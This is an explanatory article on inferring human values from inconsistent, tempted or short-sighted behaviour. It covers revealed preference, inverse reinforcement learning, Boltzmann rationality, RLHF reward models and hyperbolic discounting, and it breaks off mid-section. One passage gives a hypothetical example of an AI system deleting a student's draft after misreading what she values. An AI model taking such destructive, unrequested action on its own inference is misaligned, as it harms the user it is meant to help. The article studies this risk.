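# Inferring human values from inconsistent and boundedly rational behaviour

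## Reading values from choices, and how people depart from rational choice

Value inference means working out what people care about from what they do. Economists do this when they use car sales to estimate how much drivers mind paying for fuel, and engineers do it when they build software that picks routes, articles or films for its users. The usual method infers values from choices by assuming that people choose what is best by their own standards. But people often contradict themselves, give in to temptation and plan only a few steps ahead, and they also differ from one another, so treating every choice as a true sign of what someone values will produce some errors. The problem matters to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers because many of them want AI systems to learn their goals from people, since goals that programmers write by hand tend to be wrong.

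### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave mental states out of economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry quotes his aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", the older theory that people pursue measurable amounts of pleasure. Economists now call his approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A for $20 when basket B would have cost her $18, her purchase reveals that she prefers A to B, because she could have afforded either. Most economists kept the technique but still think of preferences as something in the mind.

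The technique works only if choices hang together. The minimum requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who takes A and leaves B on one occasion never takes B and leaves A on another occasion when both are on offer. That turns out to be too little. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes, gives a person who faces three pairs:

- from A and B she takes A;
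- from B and C she takes B;
- from A and C she takes C.

She never reverses her choice on any pair, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But no utility function describes her choices. Such a function gives each option a number so that she always takes the option with the higher one. Her choices require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply that u(A) is greater than itself. If she had chosen A over C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would have fit her choices.

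So the condition has to exclude cycles of every length as well as direct reversals, and economists call this stronger version the strong axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) entry states the matching theorem for preferences, which is that over a finite set of options, a utility function represents a person's preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if she can rank any two options, even if only as equal. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Dean adds that if the observer allows that she may be indifferent between everything, any choices fit, so a test of consistency has to assume that at least some choices express a strict preference.

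The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of her preferences, so 100, 2 and 1 would describe the same choices. To find out how much she prefers A to B, an observer needs to see how she chooses between gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C. If C is set at 0 and A at 1, then B is at 3/4. Anyone who has to take risks on her behalf needs this richer scale. It still has no common unit across people, so it cannot show whether she wants A more than her neighbour does.

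Some choices break these rules for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who, out of politeness, declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but would take it if there were an orange there too. Her choices look inconsistent, but an observer can make them consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with fruit to spare" as different options. Some philosophers hold that a full description of the options always removes conflicts of this kind. But with enough redescription any pair of choices becomes consistent, and the axioms then exclude nothing. The observer therefore has to decide which differences between situations should count, and the choices alone do not settle this.

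How much this matters for values depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just patterns in choice, as Samuelson proposed, a person cannot choose against her own preferences, so there is no error to correct. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which normally explains the choice. Inferring values from faulty behaviour presupposes something like this view, because only then can a person choose an option that is worse by her own standards.

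### Reward functions, policies and planners

Revealed preference began with single choices from a menu. Much of life consists of sequences, in which one choice sets up the next. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economics and machine learning each came to infer preferences from such sequences, and find that the two fields arrived independently at much the same mathematics. Three terms from machine learning are enough to state the problem. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number saying how much the person values it; it is the utility function under another name. A policy is a full description of what the person does in every situation. Between them stands the planner, the process, with all its errors, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's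 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this in one line, with p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy:

p(R) = π

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour, which is evidence about π, to R. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that behaviour is optimal fixes p as a perfect planner and leaves R as the only unknown. Most later methods loosen this assumption to Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Both approaches need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how choices depend on values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without one, even complete knowledge of π would not determine R.

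Many systems copy a person's policy without inferring a reward function, a simpler approach called imitation learning. The copy reproduces the person's mistakes, so software trained to drive exactly like a man who brakes too late will also brake too late. It is also tied to the conditions in which the person acted. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the surroundings can affect the policy, while what the person wants may well stay the same.

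Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax had varied so little that economists had no past behaviour under a low tax to copy, so they estimated what Danish drivers wanted from cars and simulated their choices under other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

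These advantages hold only if the inferred reward function is the right one. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always fit the data perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function only restates the behaviour, so, like a copied policy, it predicts well in the original conditions but can fail in new ones.

### Ways of departing from rational choice

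People fall short of perfect planning in several ways, and each shows up differently in their behaviour. The mildest is the random slip, such as pressing the lift button for the fifth floor when going to the fourth. Slips have no consistent direction, so they average out over enough observations.

Cycles and framing effects do not average out. Suppose a man comparing three cars chooses A over B for its speed, B over C for its safety, and C over A for its looks. His choices form a cycle, like those of Dean's chooser, and he will repeat it next week if he notices the same features. Framing produces a similar inconsistency when a single option is described in two ways. A shopper picks up yoghurt labelled "90 per cent fat-free" but puts back the same yoghurt labelled "10 per cent fat". Some psychologists conclude that people construct many preferences on the spot, influenced by how the question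 is put, rather than reporting preferences they already had.

Weak will is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Her route shows that she had planned to eat at the café. Economists often model such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, a way of devaluing later rewards that makes people change their plans when a temptation is near.

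False beliefs can make behaviour look odd even in someone with a firm will. Evans and colleagues describe a second diner, who takes a long route and may be heading for a noodle shop that he doesn't know is closed. An observer who assumes the diner knows the opening hours will conclude that he likes long walks or is avoiding something on the shorter road.

People also depart from rational choice because they can only compute so much. When Dean buys a bottle in a large wine shop, it is almost certainly not his favourite of all the wines there, because he has not looked at them all. Planning is limited too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people steering a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes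 that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead let the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. Their method predicted the person's next action correctly 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for the standard method. The reward function they inferred was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better account of planning. The study shows that foresight is short and uneven, but not that the method came any closer to what the participants valued.

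Last, an observer can mistake differences between people for errors. If a couple share a shopping account, and she always buys tea and he always buys coffee, each of them is consistent, but the account's history looks like that of one person who can't decide. Economists and computer scientists call such differences heterogeneity. It also occurs within one person, who may want different things at work and at home.

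Mistaking one of these departures for another can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The likely cause is a false belief about how long writing takes. An observer who instead blames a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. In the paper's example, an AI system tries to help by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

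### The smoker who says he wants to quit

Evans and colleagues use the example of a man who smokes every day but says he wants to stop to distinguish predicting behaviour from understanding it. A model could predict nearly every cigarette he smokes and still be wrong about what he values. At least three explanations fit his behaviour, and an example with invented numbers can show how they differ.

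Perhaps he values smoking. A cigarette gives him pleasure worth 6 and does him later harm that he puts at 4. He weighs both in full and smokes because he expects a net gain of 2. When he talks of quitting, he is being polite to his doctor or wishing that smoking were harmless. Useful help then means making sure he knows the risks and otherwise leaving him alone, or even finding him a cheaper brand.

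Alternatively, he is tempted: the pleasure is worth 3 and the harm 5, so by his own reckoning each cigarette leaves him 2 worse off. But with the packet in front of him, he counts the later harm at only half its weight, 2.5, so smoking seems to leave him 0.5 better off. He smokes exactly as much as the man who values smoking. He needs counselling, medication or an arrangement made in advance, such as a friend agreeing not to lend him cigarettes even if he pleads.

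His values may also have changed. For ten years the numbers were 6 and 4, and his smoking made sense. Last month his daughter was born, and now they are 3 and 5. Nearly all of the evidence about him dates from before the birth, and his habits have not yet changed. In that case, an assistant should stop relying on the old record, cancel the standing order for cigarettes and ask him what he wants now. It should hold off on treating weak will until he turns out to need it. If he is still smoking a year later, temptation becomes the better explanation. Most inference methods do not allow for this case because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes, earlier work on modelling human error assumes that a person's policy stays fixed over time.

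The smoker's statement that he wants to quit is also ambiguous. An observer can treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to his own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour to explain along with the smoking. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that 67.7 per cent of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3 per cent tried, and only 8.8 per cent succeeded. Trying takes effort, so the wish was sincere for about half of these smokers, and temptation or dependence is the natural explanation of the failures. But nearly a third did not want to quit. In a 2021 Spanish survey, *Factors and reasons for planning to quit smoking*, only 45.6 per cent of smokers intended to stop, and 13.0 per cent meant to do so within six months. An observer who explained every smoker's behaviour the same way would therefore give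 many of them the wrong help.

Researchers disagree about how to choose between such accounts, and they take five broad views. The simplest view is that errors are random noise, and that enough observations will reveal the underlying values. A second group would build known weaknesses, such as temptation and short foresight, into the planner so that an observer can allow for them. A third would have a machine learn the pattern of errors from examples instead of relying on psychologists to describe it. A fourth would discard or down-weight whatever is contradictory and keep only the self-consistent values. A fifth denies that people have settled preferences to recover, and looks for something else an assistant could serve.

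## The view that errors can be treated as random noise

Suppose a woman prefers salad to doughnuts but orders lunch so carelessly that she gets what she prefers only 60 per cent of the time. An observer can learn very little from one lunch. After 101 lunches, there is a 98 per cent chance that the dish she has ordered more often is the one she prefers. The observer does not need to know why she slips, as long as her slips are independent of one another and she orders the dish she prefers more than half the time.

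The best argument for treating errors as noise is that even if people have many biases, they still choose what they value on average, as long as those biases are small and point in different directions. The observer also has to estimate only one number, how reliable people's choices are, instead of picking among rival psychological theories, any of which might be wrong.

### From Luce's choice rule to reward models

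The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the view its standard form in 1959. His model, as Decision Science News explains in an obituary of Luce, assigns every option a positive strength. The probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the available options. If doughnuts have strength 7 and salad has strength 3, a person choosing between them orders doughnuts 7 times in 10 on average. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same rule for pairs in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way.

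Boltzmann rationality connects these strengths to values:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β is the rationality coefficient, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best action. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options, where only the difference between their values matters.

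The exponential follows if, as Pitis (2026) assumes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu. Suppose a one-point advantage makes a person twice as likely to take the better option as the worse one. If A is a point better than B, and B a point better than C, she takes A twice as often as B and B twice as often as C, so she takes A four times as often as C. A two-point advantage must therefore give odds of 4 to 1, and a three-point advantage 8 to 1. Only an exponential function multiplies the odds by the same factor for each added point. The argument only works with at least three options, because with two, any rule that favours the better one satisfies the assumption.

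Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula for a person who settles for a good enough option. They assume only that her choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average, then use the most random pattern of choices that fits this assumption. A larger shortfall gives a lower coefficient. Neither derivation is evidence about how people choose, and Pitis offers his axioms as rules for designing artificial agents.

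Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the formula to sequences of choices. To learn what taxi drivers look for in a route, they recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. One earlier method selects a reward function that makes the observed routes clearly better than any others, which works badly when the drivers are imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues required only that their model match the drivers on average, with the same mileage on each type of road and the same number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes meet that condition. They chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages, and this choice yields Boltzmann's distribution.

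On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the predicted route covered an average of 78.8 per cent of the distance actually driven. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and the earlier method gave 75.3. If the drivers' reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features, matching the averages also guarantees that the learned policy does as well as the drivers did by their own standards, but not that it does better. If all the drivers overused the motorway out of habit, the averages would include that overuse, and the learned reward would wrongly show a preference for motorways.

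The formula reached today's AI systems through comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network to give each clip a reward, so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicted the answers well. With about an hour of human feedback, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand. Developers of language models now do the same with pairs of written responses, and call the fitted network a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry version as canonical. Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of behaviour also fit the formula. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting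 it carry on.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this assumes about raters. Each response has one true value. Each rater adds a private error to that value and picks whichever response then looks better, and the errors are independent from one comparison to the next. These assumptions are strong, but the paper also explains why a reward model can still work if some of them are somewhat wrong. Software that only has to produce the best response needs to rank responses correctly, but doesn't need their exact values. The ranking can still be right if the errors follow a somewhat different curve from the one in the formula.

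However, this setting allows less averaging than the lunch example suggests. Sun and colleagues point out that raters usually compare a given pair of responses only once. The network therefore has to average over similar responses, and errors cancel only if raters do not make the same mistake about all of them.

### Unreliable choosers and weak preferences

Now take a woman who orders a doughnut over a salad 7 times in 10. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of 7 to 3 equal exp(β × the difference in value). Taking logarithms,

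β × (value of doughnut − value of salad) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. If β is 1, doughnuts are worth 0.85 more to her than salad. If β is 0.1, they are worth 8.5 more, and she has a strong preference but orders carelessly. If β is 10, they are worth only 0.085 more, and she chooses carefully but has only a slight preference. In all three cases she orders doughnuts 7 times in 10, so observing more of her choices would not distinguish between them. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right coefficient is meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed.

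This does little harm for one person choosing in one kind of situation. If the product is 0.85 for doughnuts over salad and 1.7 for tea over coffee, the second preference is twice as strong, whatever β is. Problems arise when reliability varies between situations. If she orders lunch in a rush but plans her holidays with care, and also picks the beach over the mountains 7 times in 10, the product is 0.85 for both lunch and holidays, but her preference about lunch may be much stronger. An assistant that has to sacrifice one preference to satisfy the other would then choose wrongly. Pooling the choices of several people raises the same difficulty.

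Researchers can separate the two quantities by fixing a scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual users, requires each user's weights on different qualities to add up to 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Fixing the scale yields a definite coefficient, but only because it gives everyone the same range of values by definition. Someone who cares little about any of the outcomes will therefore look like someone who chooses carelessly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers commonly take the cruder approach of assuming a coefficient of 1, so any difference in reliability ends up in the estimated rewards.

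### A temptation that usually wins

Suppose instead that the woman thinks salad is better for her, wants to eat it, and gives in to the doughnut 7 times in 10. The formula cannot represent her, because β is never negative and so she would have to choose the better option at least half the time. An observer who uses the formula must therefore conclude that she values doughnuts more.

Collecting more data makes this worse. After 10 lunches, 7 of them doughnuts, a standard 95 per cent interval for the product runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so the observer leans towards doughnuts but cannot rule out that she prefers salad. After 1,000 lunches, 700 of them doughnuts, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.98, and the observer is wrongly confident that she prefers doughnuts. Averaging removes errors that favour neither option, but it does not remove the effect of temptation, which pushes her towards doughnuts.

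Assuming that she is less reliable does not help either. A lower coefficient requires a bigger difference in value to explain the same 7 in 10, so the best-fitting estimate moves further towards doughnuts.

Menus with similar options cause a separate problem. Suppose she is indifferent between salad and doughnuts and tosses a coin, but the shop sells ten kinds of doughnut. She takes the salad half the time and each kind of doughnut one time in twenty. The odds of salad against any one doughnut are 10 to 1, so the observer infers a product of ln(10), or 2.3, in favour of salad. Pitis describes the same effect in a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases together 91 per cent of the probability. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options and modelling the choice of group first, but someone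 has to decide which options are similar.

When people make a sequence of choices, the observer must also decide whether the randomness applies to the whole sequence or to each step. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. If drivers choose at random between whole routes, each route gets a third of the traffic. If they choose at random at each junction, the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. An observer who assumes the wrong process will infer that drivers prefer some routes when they value all three equally.

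Defenders of the noise view can reply that it was only meant as an approximation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the formula is useful, but argues that inferring values accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality. Others have tried to keep the formula and adjust it. The plain formula makes errors almost impossible when one option is far better, but real raters still make them, so Christiano and colleagues assumed from the start that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This adjustment accounts for lapses of attention, but not for errors that favour one side.

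### Letting the coefficient vary

A more ambitious fix is to measure reliability separately for each kind of behaviour. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, avoided the confounding by giving people a goal. When experimenters set the reward function, the coefficient is the only unknown, so they can estimate it from how well people pursue the goal. They can then use that estimate to infer unknown rewards.

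Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their tests with simulated people on a grid of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot partway. The researchers estimated the coefficient from five responses to each of four known reward functions, then used five more responses to infer an unknown one from 1,000 candidates. They measured regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted coefficient led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true coefficient.

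Ghosal and colleagues also found that setting the coefficient too high is worse than setting it too low, so they advise erring on the low side. Suppose salad is worth 1 more than a doughnut to a person who once takes the doughnut by mistake. With a coefficient of 1, the true values give that choice a probability of 27 per cent, so the observer still considers them plausible. With a coefficient of 10, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and that one mistake leads the observer to almost rule out the true values.

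Fitting helped less when the errors were systematic. In simulations, it reduced regret compared with the default for people who were short-sighted or who fixed on the most intense moments of an experience, but it made no difference for people who were too optimistic about their chances. Even where fitting helped, an observer with an exact model of the bias often did far better. All the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour of very short-sighted people about equally well, so fitting the coefficient could not identify the right one.

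Seven human volunteers then did the task, with controls made deliberately slippery for the demonstrations. Fitting the coefficient improved inferences from demonstrations. It mattered little for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly, and it helped most when the software could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was small, and Ghosal and colleagues say that how to estimate the coefficient in practice remains an open question. Even in a larger study, a volunteer scoring points on a grid would have no temptation to resist, so a coefficient measured this way would be of little use for predicting how she behaves when offered a doughnut.

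Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give every answer its own coefficient. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most then say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a bias of this sort, and set

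β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In their main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4. An answer with D at 0.2 then gets a coefficient of 0.998, and one with D at 0.6 gets 0.002, so in practice the formula keeps some answers and drops others.

For that experiment they used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, fitted a reward model to these ratings, and used it to train a small language model. Before training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed coefficient cut this to about 1.7 per cent, while the varying coefficient raised it to 67.6 per cent. Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all gave much the same result, as expected from the confounding,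 because changing the coefficient for every comparison at once only rescales the rewards and still ranks the biased answer higher. Training with a fixed coefficient also amplified the raters' bias, since a quarter of the ratings favoured the sound answer but the trained model hardly ever gave it.

The improvement depended on how well the judging model could spot each bias. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed coefficient. For the four where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues lowered the coefficient for questions that tend to provoke bias, whichever answer the rater had given. This worked no better than a fixed coefficient. Yet this is the version that treats bias as unreliability, because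 a rater's reliability on a question should not depend on which answer she gives. The successful method discounted the answers that the judging model thought biased, which is closer to filtering the data than to modelling noise.

No human raters took part in these experiments, and every question had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer. It would not cover the woman at lunch, because a judge who marks her choice of the doughnut as a bias has already decided that she values the salad more.

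## The view that weak will and limited planning should be modelled directly

The noise model fails for the woman who gives in to the doughnut 7 times in 10 because temptation always pushes her the same way. A second group of researchers thinks this regularity can help reveal her values. A shopkeeper who knows that his scale always reads 200 grams too heavy can subtract 200 grams. Likewise, an observer who knows how temptation changes a person's choices can ask which values, combined with temptation, would have led to the choices she made.

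On this view, the observer's model of how a person plans should include a theory of human error. Researchers have built such models for temptation, false beliefs and limits on how far ahead people can think. The observer can then learn from mistakes that would otherwise be misleading, but if the theory is wrong, the observer will correct for a fault the person does not have.

### How hyperbolic discounting reverses plans

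People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists call this discounting and usually assume it is exponential, meaning that each extra week of waiting removes the same fraction of the reward's value. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind just because time passes. Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2012) give the example of a person who prefers 10 units of benefit now to 15 next week. If she discounts exponentially, she must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26, because the extra wait is one week in both cases.

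Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies the value of a reward by

1 / (1 + kd)

where d is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Evans and colleagues apply this to a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With k at 1 and the delay in days, the payments are worth this much to her today:

| When the payments come | $100 on the earlier day | $110 on the later day |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 |
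| Day 30 or day 31 | 100 / 31 = 3.23 | 110 / 32 = 3.44 |

She takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers to wait for the $110 if both payments are a month away. Waiting from today until tomorrow halves the value of the money to her, while waiting from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only about 3 per cent. Her preference switches nine days before the earlier payment, when each payment is worth $10 to her. On day 30 she faces the first choice again and takes the $100.

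A k of 1 per day is far steeper than people's real discounting of money, but it makes the reversal easy to see. When k is small, the curve is nearly flat and people rarely reverse their plans. In the simulations of *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), people with a k of 2 or more abandoned their plans, and people with a k of 0.5 or less kept to them. One formula can therefore describe both kinds of person, and an observer can infer from someone's behaviour which kind they are.

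Economists often use a simpler version that discounts future costs and benefits exponentially and also reduces them all by the same extra fraction. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) mentions a study that applied it to women's decisions about mammograms, where the inconvenience comes now and the benefit later.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

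A person's choices depend on both her discount curve and whether she foresees that her preferences will reverse. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive if she expects her future self to weigh things as she does now, and sophisticated if she predicts her future choices correctly. Their example of a naive planner is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop.

For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, a meal at the café is worth 10, and k is 1 per minute. The doughnut shop is three minutes from her home, and the café is two minutes further along the same road.

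| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 10 / 6 = 1.67 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 |

At home she prefers the café and sets out for it, but when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, she prefers the doughnut and goes in.

Beth has the same values and the same k, but she is sophisticated. She knows that if she takes Alice's route she will eat a doughnut, which is worth 1.5 to her when she is at home. If a back street avoids the shop and adds half a minute, the café is worth 10 / 6.5, or 1.54, and she takes the back street. If the detour adds a full minute, the café is worth only 1.43, so she walks to the doughnut shop, knowing she will eat a doughnut there. An observer therefore cannot assume that people who understand their weaknesses will always avoid temptation.

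An observer who knows the other numbers can also use Alice's route to estimate how much she likes the café. She set out towards it, so its value must be more than 9. At 9, it would be worth 1.5 from home, the same as the doughnut. She gave in at the shop door, so its value must be less than 18. At 18, it would be worth 6 there, again the same as the doughnut. If she had walked straight past the shop, the observer would have had no upper limit, so observers can sometimes learn more from a lapse than from steady behaviour.

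However, the observer does not know k. If k is 0.5, the café must be worth between 8.4 and 12, and if k is 3, between 9.6 and 42. He therefore has to estimate her values and her weakness for immediate rewards together.

### Inferring values, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues do this with a formula for how a person chooses and a search over everything in it that the observer does not know. In the notation of the earlier sections, with β for the rationality coefficient, the formula is:

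probability of action a ∝ exp(β × V(a, d))

V(a, d) = R(a) / (1 + kd) + expected V(next action, d + 1)

The first line is Boltzmann's rule, so people still make random slips. The second line gives the value of an action as its reward, discounted for the delay, plus the value of whatever the person expects to do next. The two types of planner differ only in that expectation. Both use a delay of 0 when they act. Alice predicts her next action with a delay of d + 1, as if it will still be in the future when she chooses it, while Beth predicts it with the delay of 0 that she will actually use.

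The formula allows for false beliefs by averaging the value of each action over the possibilities the person considers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A diner who is 90 per cent sure that the noodle shop is open gives that possibility a weight of 0.9, even if the shop has closed. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities on new evidence, so she changes her plan when she sees the closed door.

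The observer now has five unknowns: what the person values, what she believes, whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated, how steeply she discounts, and how often she slips. Evans and colleagues begin by treating all settings of these unknowns within set ranges as equally likely. For each combination on a grid, they calculate how probable the observed route would be under it. Combinations that make the route likely gain probability and the others lose it. Each explanation ends up with a probability, and the observer can keep several until more evidence comes in.

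The method leaves two main explanations for Alice's route. Either she moves almost at random, or she is naive and values the café slightly more than the doughnut. Beth's longer route passes near the noodle shop, so another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. If she was confident that it was open, the route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether she likes them. The observer's conclusion about her tastes therefore depends on what he thinks she knew.

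In the most interesting case, the same person eats at the doughnut shop on two trips and takes the long way round to the café on another. Under a model without temptation, the best explanation is that she prefers doughnuts and the café trip was a slip. The method of Evans and colleagues gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, because the long detour makes most sense as an effort to avoid temptation. The probability is higher if the observer assumes from the start that very random behaviour is unlikely. Still, 59 per cent only slightly favours the explanation that she prefers the café, and three trips could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

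### Comparing the model with human judges

Nobody knows what an invented diner values, so Evans and colleagues compared their method with human judgement, reasoning that people have a lifetime of practice at inferring what others want in everyday situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they had already seen her go to the café twice. They then rated four explanations for the route from 1 to 3. People who saw Alice's route rated temptation by the doughnut highest, ahead of wanting variety, preferring doughnuts and finding the café too far away. Those who saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest, ahead of wanting variety, enjoying the walk and hoping to try the noodle shop.

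The second experiment removed those hints, so participants knew nothing about the diner's past or what she knew. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation. The method's top three explanations matched theirs in both cases, and it also ranked temptation lower. In Alice's case, this is because temptation explains her route only if the café's value falls within a certain range, while "she didn't know there was a closer doughnut shop" works for many values.

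Fifty people saw the three trips in the last experiment, and 54 per cent of them thought the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their margin of error is 7 points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split. An even split would still suggest that people weren't simply counting meals, because nearly all of them would then have said she preferred doughnuts.

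These experiments show that the method's inferences about temptation roughly match people's. Both could still be wrong, because they might rest on the same folk theory, one that overstates temptation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human opinion and trying more realistic situations as priorities.

### False beliefs about what comes next

When Christiano and colleagues trained software on people's comparisons of video clips, they assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward. But someone watching clips of chess will prefer one in which her side captures the queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. Software that counts only what happens in the clip will learn that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

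Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a formula that combines the reward within the clip with how well the person expects things to go after it ends. The software estimates both from her choices. Only the reward describes her values, so her expectations can be wrong without distorting the estimate of those values.

They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought highly of the other corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because the person then had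 the same expectations for both clips and those expectations could not affect her choice.

A real person would never answer 15,000 questions about a grid of 25 squares. The simulated people also chose exactly as the formula assumed. The test therefore shows that values and beliefs can be told apart in principle, but not how well the method works for people who form expectations differently.

### Whether a reversal comes from temptation

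Hyperbolic choices may have a cause other than weak will. Economists have derived the same curve for perfectly patient people who find the distant future hard to imagine. Such a person guesses how good a later reward will be, and her guesses get vaguer the further ahead she looks. If she is sensible, she gives a vaguer guess less weight and relies more on what is normal for rewards of that kind. If her uncertainty grows in proportion to the delay, she should give her guess a weight of exactly 1/(1 + kd). She may reverse her plans as Alice does, but because she sees the options more clearly when they are close.

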